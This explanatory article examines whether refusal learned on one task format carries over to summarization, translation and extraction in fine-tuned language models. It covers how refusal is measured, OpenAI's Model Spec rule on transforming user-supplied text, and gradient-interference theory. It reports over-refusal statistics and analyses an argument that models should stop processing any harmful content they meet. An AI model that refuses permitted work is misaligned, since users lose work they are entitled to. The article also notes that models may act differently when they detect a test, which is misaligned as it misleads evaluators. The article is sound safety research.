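# Whether refusal learned on one task carries over to other tasks when language models are fine-tuned

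## What transfer of safety behaviour between tasks means

Transfer of safety behaviour between tasks is a change in how a model handles harmful material in one kind of task, caused by training it on another. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. People also give these models text to summarize, translate, classify or extract facts from, and that text can contain harmful material too. Transfer matters because refusal training has concentrated on plain questions and answers, as Fu, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (2024).

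### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function, typically with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to make the words that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text, but it does not reliably follow instructions, let alone decline them.

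Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow instructions. The developer continues training it on instructions paired with good answers. Many of these pairs come from older language-processing datasets, with a template such as "Summarize the article below" added to each example. The training data therefore contains many requests to summarize or translate a text where the right answer is to do the task.

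Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer either trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals or uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards refusals of harmful requests. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists methods that use short template refusals, long safety reasoning from a stronger model, or refusals that the target model wrote after being instructed to refuse. The safety datasets that Fu and colleagues surveyed all consist of chat or question answering.

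Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning and refusal training are both examples. Customers also fine-tune models, as when a company might take a model that already refuses well and train it on ten thousand of its own support tickets.

Fine-tuning every parameter takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two smaller matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The layer then computes with W + BA. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Because BA can change the layer along at most r independent directions, results from a LoRA experiment may not hold for full fine-tuning.

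### One passage in four formats

A task format is the kind of work a prompt asks for and the form of the answer. Suppose someone has a one-page guide to writing fake product reviews, which is about as mild as harmful text gets. The guide's content can reach a model in at least four ways:

| Task format | What the user types |
|---|---|
| Open question | How do I write fake reviews that a shop won't detect? |
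| Summary | Summarize the article below in three sentences. [the guide] |
| Translation | Translate the article below from English to Chinese. [the guide] |
| Extraction | List every piece of advice in the article below. [the guide] |

The open question requires the model to supply the advice, whereas in the other three prompts the user already has it and the model only shortens, reorders or translates it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a harmful task, whose intent is bad whatever text comes with it, from a harmless task that contains harmful content. Whether a model should refuse the second kind is a separate question, which developers' rules address.

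### Three questions that papers often merge

Write R(f, θ) for the share of harmful test inputs in format f that a model with parameters θ refuses.

1. Does a released model refuse equally across formats? This compares R(A, θ) with R(B, θ) for a single finished model.
2. Does refusal newly taught in format A appear in format B? Here a researcher starts from θ₀, trains refusal on A alone to reach θ₁, and looks at R(B, θ₁) − R(B, θ₀).
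3. Does refusal survive later training on another task? The researcher trains the refusing model θ₁ further, on data that may be entirely harmless, to reach θ₂, and looks at R(A, θ₂) − R(A, θ₁).

Strictly speaking, only the second and third questions are about transfer, because answering them means measuring a change that training caused. When training on one task makes the model worse at another, the effect is usually called interference. In theory, it arises when a training step that lowers the error on one task raises the error on the other.

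Refusal training can transfer strongly between formats and still leave a large gap between them. For example, training on questions might raise refusal there from 10% to 95% and, as a side effect, raise refusal on translations from 5% to 40%. That is 35 points of transfer, but the finished model has a 55-point gap between formats. Equal refusal across formats wouldn't prove transfer either, because the developer may have trained on every format directly.

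*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) concludes from tests of current frontier models that refusal learned in text does not always carry over to robot control. That conclusion is about learning (question two), but the tests show a gap between two settings in finished models (question one), and nobody outside the companies knows how much robot data the training contained. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) comes closer to addressing question two because it compares an original model with two safety-tuned versions. The tuned versions were fully safe on direct requests but less safe when they had to infer the harm.

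### How researchers measure refusal

Most studies report a harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test inputs on which the model does the task. A person or a program has to decide which of the thousands of answers count as compliance.

Phrase matching takes the fewest resources of any method. Fu and colleagues searched each answer for strings such as "I cannot", "I apologize" and "As an AI", and counted the task as done if none appeared. Researchers build such lists from refusals they have already seen, so the lists can miss refusals worded differently, as Chu and colleagues point out. Phrase matching can also fail on transformation tasks, which rework text the user supplies. A list of English phrases misses a refusal written in Chinese, and it may flag a faithful summary as a refusal if somebody apologizes in the original passage.

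Some answers both refuse and comply. Chu and colleagues describe models that decline to write a story from a sexual passage and offer a summary of that story instead. Written rules help classify such answers, but the rules vary between studies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, an on-topic answer without the usable specifics as refusal, and a reply that only asks for the missing text as ambiguous.

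A model judge is a second language model that reads the answer and labels it. It can be an ordinary chat model or one trained for the job, such as the small model that Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, which was fine-tuned on human judgments of refusals. A judge handles odd phrasing better than a phrase list does, but it makes its own errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge labelled 43 safe answers unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones, apparently because it reacted to the topic. Judges also do worse on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on open violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Their agreement with humans can also vary by language, which is a problem for tests of translation. In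 *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of most of the Indian languages agreed closely with the judge (a kappa of 0.85 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa for Telugu was 0.56, and four prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements.

Moderation classifiers, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, check whether the answer contains harmful content, not whether the model declined. Chu and colleagues chose that API after testing several classifiers on 600 human-labelled answers, where it agreed with people 81% of the time. Its results can differ from those of phrase matching. If a model labels a vile article "negative" in a sentiment task, Fu and colleagues would count the answer because the model did the task, but a moderation classifier would not, because the one-word answer contains nothing harmful. Percentages from the two kinds of study shouldn't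 be presented together without a warning that they measure different things.

Researchers check other labels against human labels, which are slow to produce. Chu and colleagues' two annotators spent more than 300 hours labelling and still disagreed occasionally, for example because one of them didn't know an obscure slur.

Judging errors distort a comparison between formats most when their rate varies with the format. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful inputs both as questions and as translations, and the judge misses 5% of the refusals in the first case and 30% in the second. The measured rates are then 76% and 56%, a 20-point gap, even though the true rates are equal. This is a realistic worry, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one kind of output can fail on another. Chu and colleagues went back to hand labelling for their follow-up experiments because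 changing the length and mix of the passages made the automatic tools unreliable.

### Why over-refusal belongs beside it

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032), so both need to be measured. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures. The harmful-compliance results are less reliable, because the study's two judges agreed almost perfectly on which models over-refuse (r = 0.990) but much less on which comply with harmful requests (r = 0.356).

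In a transfer experiment, a rise in refusal of harmful requests can only be interpreted alongside the refusal rate for harmless requests in the same format. If refusal training on questions raises refusal of harmful translations from 5% to 60%, but also raises refusal of harmless translations from 1% to 55%, the model has mostly learned to stop translating. Chu and colleagues argue that over-refusal does not occur in their study because all their passages are severe. That is a fair defence of the labels, but it does not show how the same models treat harmless text.

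The rates at which a model refuses harmful and harmless requests need not rise together. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the answers used in refusal training into the refusal statement and the reason for it. Training on the reason alone reduced false refusals with no systematic loss of safety.

### Why a paired test is stronger

A paired test uses the same harmful passages in every format. Chu and colleagues ran 1,357 passages through nine tasks, which gives 12,213 answers per model. Fu and colleagues gave the model each document with eight different prompts, one of them blank.

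The main benefit of testing every task on the same passages is that differences between passages can't be mistaken for an effect of the task format. Fu and colleagues' results for Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, show how large that error could be. The model processed 17.4% of summary requests and 2.3% of translation requests on their most harmful documents, and 39.0% and 19.0% on the least harmful ones. Its safety behaviour was clearly weaker on summarization in both sets. But a researcher who had tested summaries on the most harmful documents and translations on the least harmful would have compared 17.4% with 19.0% and concluded that it was, if anything, slightly weaker on translation.

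Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The variance of a difference between two scores is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive when the same items tend to be hard in both conditions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend paired comparison for this reason. They compare two models on the same questions, but the algebra is the same for one model in two formats. If a model refuses 60 of 100 passages in both formats, 30 only as questions and 10 in neither, the gap is 30 points, with a standard error of 4.6 points with pairing and 5.7 without. The gain shrinks when the second condition changes behaviour drastically. In image classification, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that pairing makes standard errors about 40% smaller under digital distortions and less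 than 10% smaller under the most extreme ones.

A paired design can still mislead if something besides the format differs. The clearest example is in Fu and colleagues' appendix, where Google's Gemini-pro summarised 28 of 100 harmful documents but translated only 4. Each set of 100 had run inside one long chat, so earlier answers could influence later ones. With a new chat for every document, the counts were 42 and 39. Prompt wording can also affect the comparison, so the study tried five prompts per task on Llama2-7B, and the differences between tasks remained. An open question is hard to pair exactly with summarisation or translation because the model has to produce the content from memory. Attaching the passage turns the task into reading comprehension, which is what Fu and colleagues tested.

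### What each kind of evidence can show

A developer's written rules describe how it wants its model to handle a harmful document. They are the only way to tell whether a difference between formats is intended or a failure, but they are not evidence of how the model behaves.

Multi-task learning experiments, which train one network on several tasks at once, can show how training on one task helps or harms another, because researchers control the experimental conditions. Most of the tasks are unrelated to refusal, so applying the results to safety relies on analogy.

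Tests of released models answer the first question for models that people use. They provide little evidence about cause, since outsiders don't know the training data. The measured refusal rates are also not entirely reliable, because a model that detects a test may refuse more than it would in ordinary use. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* acknowledges this about its own figures.

The best evidence on the second and third questions comes from controlled fine-tuning, where a researcher changes one dataset and measures the same formats before and after training. This can establish that the training caused the change. But if the experiment uses a small model, a narrow dataset and a LoRA adapter, it is uncertain whether the result holds at the scale of a commercial model, which goes through several rounds of training on far more varied data.

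Researchers look to training data and model internals to explain why refusal does or doesn't carry over. A shortage of translation examples in a safety dataset could plausibly explain why a model doesn't refuse harmful translation requests, but only retraining with more of them would test that explanation. Studies of internals look for a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity whose strength correlates with refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, and that strengthening any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. This shows that the directions can control refusal, but not that the model relies on them when it declines to translate something. Joad and colleagues don't claim that their directions cause refusal in normal use.

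## What developers say a model should do with harmful text a user supplies

A model that translates a passage it would refuse to write may be doing what its developer wants, so a low refusal rate on translations doesn't by itself show that refusal failed to carry over from questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, has a detailed rule on this.

Two examples in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) show that what the model should do depends heavily on who supplies the text. In one, a user asks for a list of everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their home addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. The model should decline to give those details. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it, and OpenAI labels a refusal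 a violation.

### From "never refuse" to three tiers

In the first draft, of May 2024, OpenAI wrote that the model should never refuse to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied. Taken literally, that leaves no room for exceptions, however bad the content. The February 2025 version, which the commentator Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, divided content into three tiers and withdrew the permission for the worst of them. The October 2025 text keeps the division:

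| Tier | Examples | May the model write it on request? | May the model transform it if the user supplies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Dangerous instructions, private personal data | No | Yes, within limits |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore | Only in a suitable context, such as science or news | Yes, within limits |

When OpenAI released the February version, it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the section on limits covered every reason it wanted its models to refuse. If the list is complete, a refusal that no rule supports is a mistake, even when it looks cautious. In one of the October 2025 examples, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German, and the model should simply translate it.

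### What the October 2025 rule allows

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should comply with "limited requests" to transform or analyse text that the user directly provides, even if the result would otherwise break the rules on restricted or sensitive content. OpenAI lists translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. The rule has root-level authority, the highest in the Spec's ranking of instructions, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can override it.

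OpenAI's main reason is that a transformed copy of a text gives little dangerous help to someone who already has the original. Ordinary software can also translate, encode and spell-check text, and people have legitimate reasons to process ugly material, such as content moderation.

Most of the limits follow from the idea that the output should contain nothing harmful that the input lacked. The model shouldn't fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details or correct instructions that someone intends to use for harm. It also shouldn't fetch disallowed text from a link or a title. If a user pastes in a drug recipe with one temperature missing, the model may translate the recipe with the gap left in, but it may not supply the temperature, even if the user is a researcher with a good reason for asking. The exception covers only information, so a model can't take a forbidden action and justify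 it as "translating" the user's written plan.

The exception leaves OpenAI's other rules in place. The most important is that if the user reveals an illegal purpose, the model should refuse even help that it would give in another context. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but should refuse if the user says they want the volume in order to buy enough explosives. Presumably the model should also refuse to translate the recipe for a user who says they plan to use it.

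Researchers can use these limits to test whether a model that translates a drug recipe is following the rule or whether its refusal training did not carry over to translation. A model following the rule will translate the recipe but decline to complete or correct it, and will stop translating once the user announces a plan to make the drug. If refusal doesn't extend to translation, stating the plan should make little difference. The test is imperfect because a model can match the rule by accident, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

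### The 2026 revision and other developers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, a short list of harms that OpenAI says its models should never facilitate, did not change. The stated purpose of root-level rules shifted somewhat from preventing physical harm towards preventing exposure of private information and breaches of the law.

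OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on context, memory, personalization and oversight. It also mentions unspecified changes to "some behavioral defaults" but does not mention transformation. This omission is weak evidence that the rule survived, and it doesn't show whether the wording changed. The greater stress on what users really want could also affect borderline requests, by making the model either readier to recognise a moderator's purpose or quicker to suspect a bad one. The October 2025 wording is more relevant to the published experiments, because Chu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 months before the reorganization.

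The Model Spec covers only OpenAI's models. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Constantin notes that Microsoft published one in September 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A document like that probably leaves more decisions about harmful user-supplied text to the model's judgement.

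OpenAI's exception doesn't apply to other companies' models. If a Llama or Gemini model translates a harmful article, that is a failure of training only if Meta or Google wanted it to do something else.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Older refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that look harmful and answer all others in full. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Under this approach the model should judge whether its answer is safe, and give as much help as it safely can.

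In the October 2025 examples, a user who asks for a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS instead gets an outline of how such pamphlets work and of the warning signs of radicalization. A user who asks for an explicit story gets a non-explicit one. OpenAI still recommends outright refusal when someone asks how to multiply a tiny sample of a pathogen. Under the rule on illicit intent, the model also still judges the request, because the volume of a sphere is harmless whoever asks for it.

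Safe completion has different consequences for each kind of transformation task. Suppose the input is a page of instructions for making a weapon:

- A classifier's output might be the single word "dangerous", which is safe under any standard.
- A summary can state that the page describes a weapon and its main parts while leaving out the quantities and the order of assembly. It is less useful than a full summary, but it is still a summary.
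- A translation has no such middle course. Without the quantities it is a defective translation, and a reader who doesn't know the original language won't notice the omission unless the model mentions it.

Under its transformation exception, OpenAI considers how much harmful detail the model adds to the input. A faithful translation of the page adds almost none. If OpenAI looked at the output alone, it would have to treat that translation like a page the model had written itself.

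A moderation classifier that checks only the output can't measure whether a model broke OpenAI's rule, because it will flag even a faithful translation of a hateful article. A judge would also need to see the original article.

### The argument from professional ethics

Chu and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that a morally conscious person who found harmful material during an ordinary task would stop and report it, and that a well-aligned model should likewise recognise the material and stop processing it. They mainly compare the model to a professional translator. By their account, the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession, such as material on weapon production. They also cite the case of a man named Mehanna, whom an American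 court convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda that included translating extremist books and videos into English for a website.

The Mehanna case shows a weakness in OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI asks what the user gains from the transformed text, and someone who can read the Arabic original gains almost nothing from an English copy. But the English copy was for other people. When a translation is going to be published, the relevant question is how much it adds to what its readers could already get, and it can add a great deal.

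The translators' code is a less convincing guide. A test of harm to the public interest doesn't require a translator to refuse every hateful passage, since translating a threat for the police serves the public interest. Human translators also usually know who is paying them and can ask what the text is for. OpenAI tells its models never to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. It relies partly on measures outside the model, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to decide. Arguably, a translator who knew nothing about the client ought to be more careful, and I don't think OpenAI's text answers that objection.

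Chu and colleagues worry that a model might go beyond translating a harmful document and elaborate on it from its own knowledge, which OpenAI also forbids. OpenAI's exception for supplied text covers only some of their nine test tasks. It covers translation, summarization and polishing, which use mainly the supplied text, as long as the polishing doesn't improve dangerous details. It doesn't cover extending the passage or writing new posts on its topic, because these require new material. Explanation is harder to classify, because OpenAI permits analysis but not the clarification of harmful instructions. An average over all nine tasks therefore mixes behaviour that OpenAI wants with behaviour that it prohibits. OpenAI allows translation, the task that Chu and colleagues single out as especially likely to produce harmful responses.

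### Three cases

Suppose a moderator pastes in a post full of slurs and asks a model whether it breaks a site's rules. OpenAI's position sensibly allows the model to answer, since classification is on its list of permitted tasks, moderation is one of its stated reasons for the exception, and the output is only a label. A model that stopped whenever it met harmful content would be useless for this job. Chu and colleagues needed a model that processes such content, since they used OpenAI's Moderation API to select their harmful passages. Classification isn't among their nine tasks, so their position may not extend to it, but their general principle as worded would cover it.

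A reporter might ask a model to translate an armed group's recruitment pamphlet into English. OpenAI's transformation rule favours translating it. Its separate rule on extremism bars content that praises or aids violent movements but allows factual discussion in news reporting, and in one of its examples the model quotes a line of propaganda and clearly labels it as such. A labelled translation would fit both rules. But a recruiter could make the same request, and the English version would work equally well for recruitment. Refusing everyone would deprive reporters and researchers of a useful tool, while a recruiter who can read the original could translate it without help. That favours translation when nothing suggests the user plans to distribute the pamphlet. The model should decline to make the pamphlet more persuasive, because it would then be adding propaganda of its own.

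The argument for refusal is much stronger when a user asks the model to translate weapon instructions. Read literally, the October 2025 text allows the model to translate them as they stand, because they are restricted content and the exception applies to restricted content. Yet OpenAI's red lines rule out facilitating the creation of biological or nuclear weapons, and the rule on illicit behaviour forbids actionable guidance. OpenAI also tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Its two worked examples of transformation, the question about weed and the alumni directory, are too mild to show which provision should take precedence.

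OpenAI's claim that the user already has the content is also weakest here. Someone who has a bomb-making manual in a language they can't read doesn't know what it says. OpenAI points out that other translation software exists, but translating technical text often requires working out what an ambiguous term or a garbled step means, which comes close to the clarification that OpenAI forbids. Few people have a legitimate need for such a translation, and providing one to the wrong person could lead to many deaths. Refusal is the better policy for the most dangerous weapons, and a model that translates the instructions has a safety problem even if a literal reading of the exception would permit it.

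## Theory: how training on one task changes another

A model uses the same parameters to answer questions and translate text, so a training step on one task can change how it does the other. For a single small step, calculus gives the direction and approximate size of that change.

### One small step

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a task, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. For refusal, a natural loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives a reference refusal to a harmful input. L_B(θ) is the loss on task B at parameters θ. Its gradient, g_B, lists the slope of the loss for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

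Suppose a training step moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηu, where u is the direction of the update and the learning rate η is a small positive number. Expanding L_B around θ gives

L_B(θ − ηu) − L_B(θ) = −η⟨g_B, u⟩ + O(η²)

The inner product ⟨g_B, u⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of g_B and u. It equals their lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them. O(η²) stands for terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate, so a nonzero inner product determines the outcome of a small enough step.

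If the step trains task A alone by plain gradient descent, u is g_A, and B's loss changes by about −η⟨g_A, g_B⟩. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, use the sign of this inner product to define transfer and interference between two training examples:

- If it is positive, learning A lowers B's loss, which is positive transfer.
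- If it is negative, learning A raises B's loss, which is interference.
- If it is zero, learning A does nothing to B, to first order.

Training on one task can help or harm another only if the two share parameters, because the gradients of tasks that rely on entirely separate parameters have an inner product of zero.

Because the inner product of the two tasks' gradients is the same in either order, a step on A changes B's loss, to first order, by as much as a step on B changes A's. Measured effects can still be unequal if they are calculated relative to each task's starting loss. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) takes a step on one task and computes 1 − (loss after)/(loss before) for another. On this measure, a drop of 0.1 is 5% if the loss was 2, but 50% if it was 0.2.

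In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study the same effect between individual examples in language models. In the version that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses, a training step on prompt x with answer y changes the log-probabilities of the next word after another prompt x′ by about −η·A·K·G, where η is the learning rate. G is the training signal, which represents how the step shifts the probability of each word after x. K measures how much the same parameters control the model's output on both prompts, and A converts the result into changes in log-probability at x′. Suppose x is a harmful question and x′ is a harmful translation request. If K is close to zero, learning to refuse the question barely changes the response to the translation request, even if the training signal is strong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first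 word of the answer, because that word largely determines whether the model goes on to refuse.

A lower refusal loss doesn't always raise the refusal rate R(f, θ). If training raises the probability of refusing a translation from 1% to 30%, and the model always gives its most probable answer, it may still translate every time. Counting refusals would then show no transfer, even though the loss had fallen considerably.

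### When the first-order result fails

The next term in the expansion is (η²/2)uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes change. When the step is large, this term can change whether the loss rises or falls. For example, if ⟨g_B, u⟩ is 1 and uᵀHu is 100, the loss changes by −η + 50η², so it falls by 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.01 but rises by 0.075 at a learning rate of 0.05.

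The first-order result is also nearly useless for a model that has already learned to refuse perfectly. The gradient of the refusal loss is zero at its minimum, so the formula predicts that further training cannot damage refusal. Any damage must come from the curvature of the loss, which the formula leaves out. The formula is therefore a better guide to whether new refusal training spreads to another format than to whether old refusal training survives.

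Gradients change over many training steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a path that starts perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety and later bends towards one of them. A model with two parameters, x and y, can show this. Its task loss is −x + xy, its refusal loss is ½λy², where λ is a positive constant, and training starts at (0, 0).

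1. The task gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step moves the model to (η, 0). Since y is still zero, refusal is untouched.
2. At the new point the task gradient is (−1, η), so the second step moves y to −η².
3. After k steps, y is about −(kη)²/2 and the refusal loss is about λ(kη)⁴/8, as long as kη is small.

Training for twice as long therefore does 16 times the damage. Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth for models in general, under three conditions. Safety behaviour must be sensitive almost only to changes along a few directions, the fine-tuning gradient must start nearly perpendicular to those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn the path towards them. They call the damage inevitable, which is true only if all three conditions hold. They checked the first on real models but did not measure the third, because it requires too much computation.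 The proof establishes that the mechanism can work, but not how much of the damage in practice it explains.

The curvature of the safety loss also changes during training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training flattened it and that harmless fine-tuning made it sharper again in some of the last layers. So a method that finds the sensitive directions only once, before fine-tuning, may end up protecting the wrong ones.

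The first-order approximation becomes less useful as fine-tuning moves the model further from its starting point. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Where that distance is small, gradients measured at the start remain informative. Even an accurate one-step measurement can be a poor guide to a full training run. Fifty and colleagues point out that, for some simple quadratic losses, the partner task that helps a target task more in one step leaves it with a higher loss after joint training than the other partner would.

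### PCGrad

Multi-task training usually adds the tasks' gradients and steps against the sum. Gradient surgery alters the gradients before adding them. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients".

Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. Yu and colleagues stress that conflict alone does no harm, since the plain sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They attribute the harm to conflict combined with two other conditions. The first is a large difference in the gradients' lengths, which lets the longer one dominate the sum. They measure this with 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. The second is high curvature along the step, which makes the dominant task improve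 less, and the other task worsen more, than their slopes predict. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports all three together in a large image model trained on two objectives at once.

PCGrad removes the conflict and leaves the other two conditions alone. At each training step it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of every task in the batch, and make a working copy of each.
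2. For task i, go through the other tasks in random order. For each task j, compute the inner product of i's working copy with j's original gradient.
3. If it is negative, replace the working copy gᵢ with gᵢ − (⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩/‖gⱼ‖²)gⱼ. This deletes the part of gᵢ that opposes gⱼ and leaves a vector perpendicular to gⱼ. If it is zero or positive, change nothing.
4. Repeat for every task, add up the working copies, and pass the sum to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

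### A worked example

A model with two parameters might have gradient g_S = (1, 0) for the refusal loss on questions and g_T = (−3, 4) for the loss on another task, such as summarizing news articles. The inner product of the two gradients is −3, so they conflict.

The plain sum is (−2, 4). Its inner product with g_S is −2, so the refusal loss rises by about 2η. Its inner product with g_T is 6 + 16 = 22, so the task loss falls by about 22η.

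PCGrad projects both gradients:

- g_S becomes (1, 0) + (3/25)(−3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48).
- g_T becomes (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4).

They add up to (0.64, 4.48), which lowers the refusal loss by about 0.64η. The task's gain shrinks to 16η.

PCGrad alters the gradients of both tasks. *CORD* (2026) contrasts it with A-GEM, an earlier method that alters only the gradient of the task currently in training and leaves the protected task's gradient unchanged. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of one-sided projection to protect refusal during fine-tuning. In the example, one-sided projection gives (0, 4) + (1, 0) = (1, 4).

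| Update | Direction | Change in refusal loss | Change in task loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | +2η | −22η | −20η |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.64η | −16η | −16.64η |
| One-sided projection | (1, 4) | −η | −13η | −14η |

In this example, both kinds of gradient surgery protect refusal but lower the total loss more slowly than the plain sum of the gradients, which gives the steepest descent for a small step. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches a total loss at least as low after one step if the gradients conflict strongly enough for their difference in length, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. The example meets the conflict condition, with a cosine of −0.6 and a length measure of 0.38. It can't meet the curvature condition, which would require curvature 1.024 times its maximum possible value. Yu and colleagues also prove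 that PCGrad converges for two convex losses if the step is at most 1/L, where L limits how fast the gradient of the total loss can change. The proof of one-step improvement requires a step of at least 2/L, so no step size satisfies both.

In the example, the refusal loss rose mainly because the task gradient was much longer than the refusal gradient. A plain sum of the two gradients raises the refusal loss only if the task gradient's length, multiplied by the size of the negative cosine, exceeds the refusal gradient's length. Here 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is more than 1. At a cosine of −0.16, the most negative that Yi and colleagues measured, the task gradient would have to be more than six times as long as the refusal gradient to raise the refusal loss.

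If the two gradients have equal length, projection achieves nothing that a higher learning rate wouldn't. Let both have length r and let c be their negative cosine. Then ⟨g₁, g₂⟩/r² = c, so PCGrad turns g₁ into g₁ − cg₂ and g₂ into g₂ − cg₁. The sum is

(g₁ − cg₂) + (g₂ − cg₁) = (1 − c)(g₁ + g₂)

When two conflicting gradients have the same length r and the cosine of the angle between them is c, PCGrad's update is their plain sum multiplied by a number between 1 and 2. The plain sum would not raise either loss, because its inner product with each gradient is r²(1 + c), which is never negative. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the sum is zero and training stops. If they are nearly perpendicular, the projections are tiny and PCGrad is almost identical to plain summing, as *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) points out.

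PCGrad also continues to favour the task with the longer gradient. For two conflicting tasks, it lowers each loss by about η‖gᵢ‖²(1 − cos²φ), where φ is the angle between the gradients. The summarization gradient is five times as long as the refusal gradient, so the summarization loss falls about 25 times as much. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves that the decrease scales with the square of the gradient's length, and shows that it scales linearly if each projected gradient is divided by its own length.

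Several things can undo the protection. With three or more tasks, a later projection may reintroduce a conflict that an earlier one removed, and PCGrad makes only one pass, according to *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026). The gradients are also noisy because they come from small random batches of data. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses PCGrad's projection to train AI agents, notes that the projection doesn't guarantee steady improvement with steps of realistic size or prevent later gradients from conflicting.

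Most training also uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately. If it multiplied the first coordinate of (0.64, 4.48) by 10, the update would be (6.4, 4.48), and the task loss would rise by 1.28η instead of falling. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) tested this in networks that solve physics equations, starting from update directions that conflicted with none of the losses. After the optimizer transformed them, up to 86.3% of updates conflicted with at least one loss. Language models might behave differently, but they are trained with the same kinds of optimizer.

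### Other ways to combine gradients

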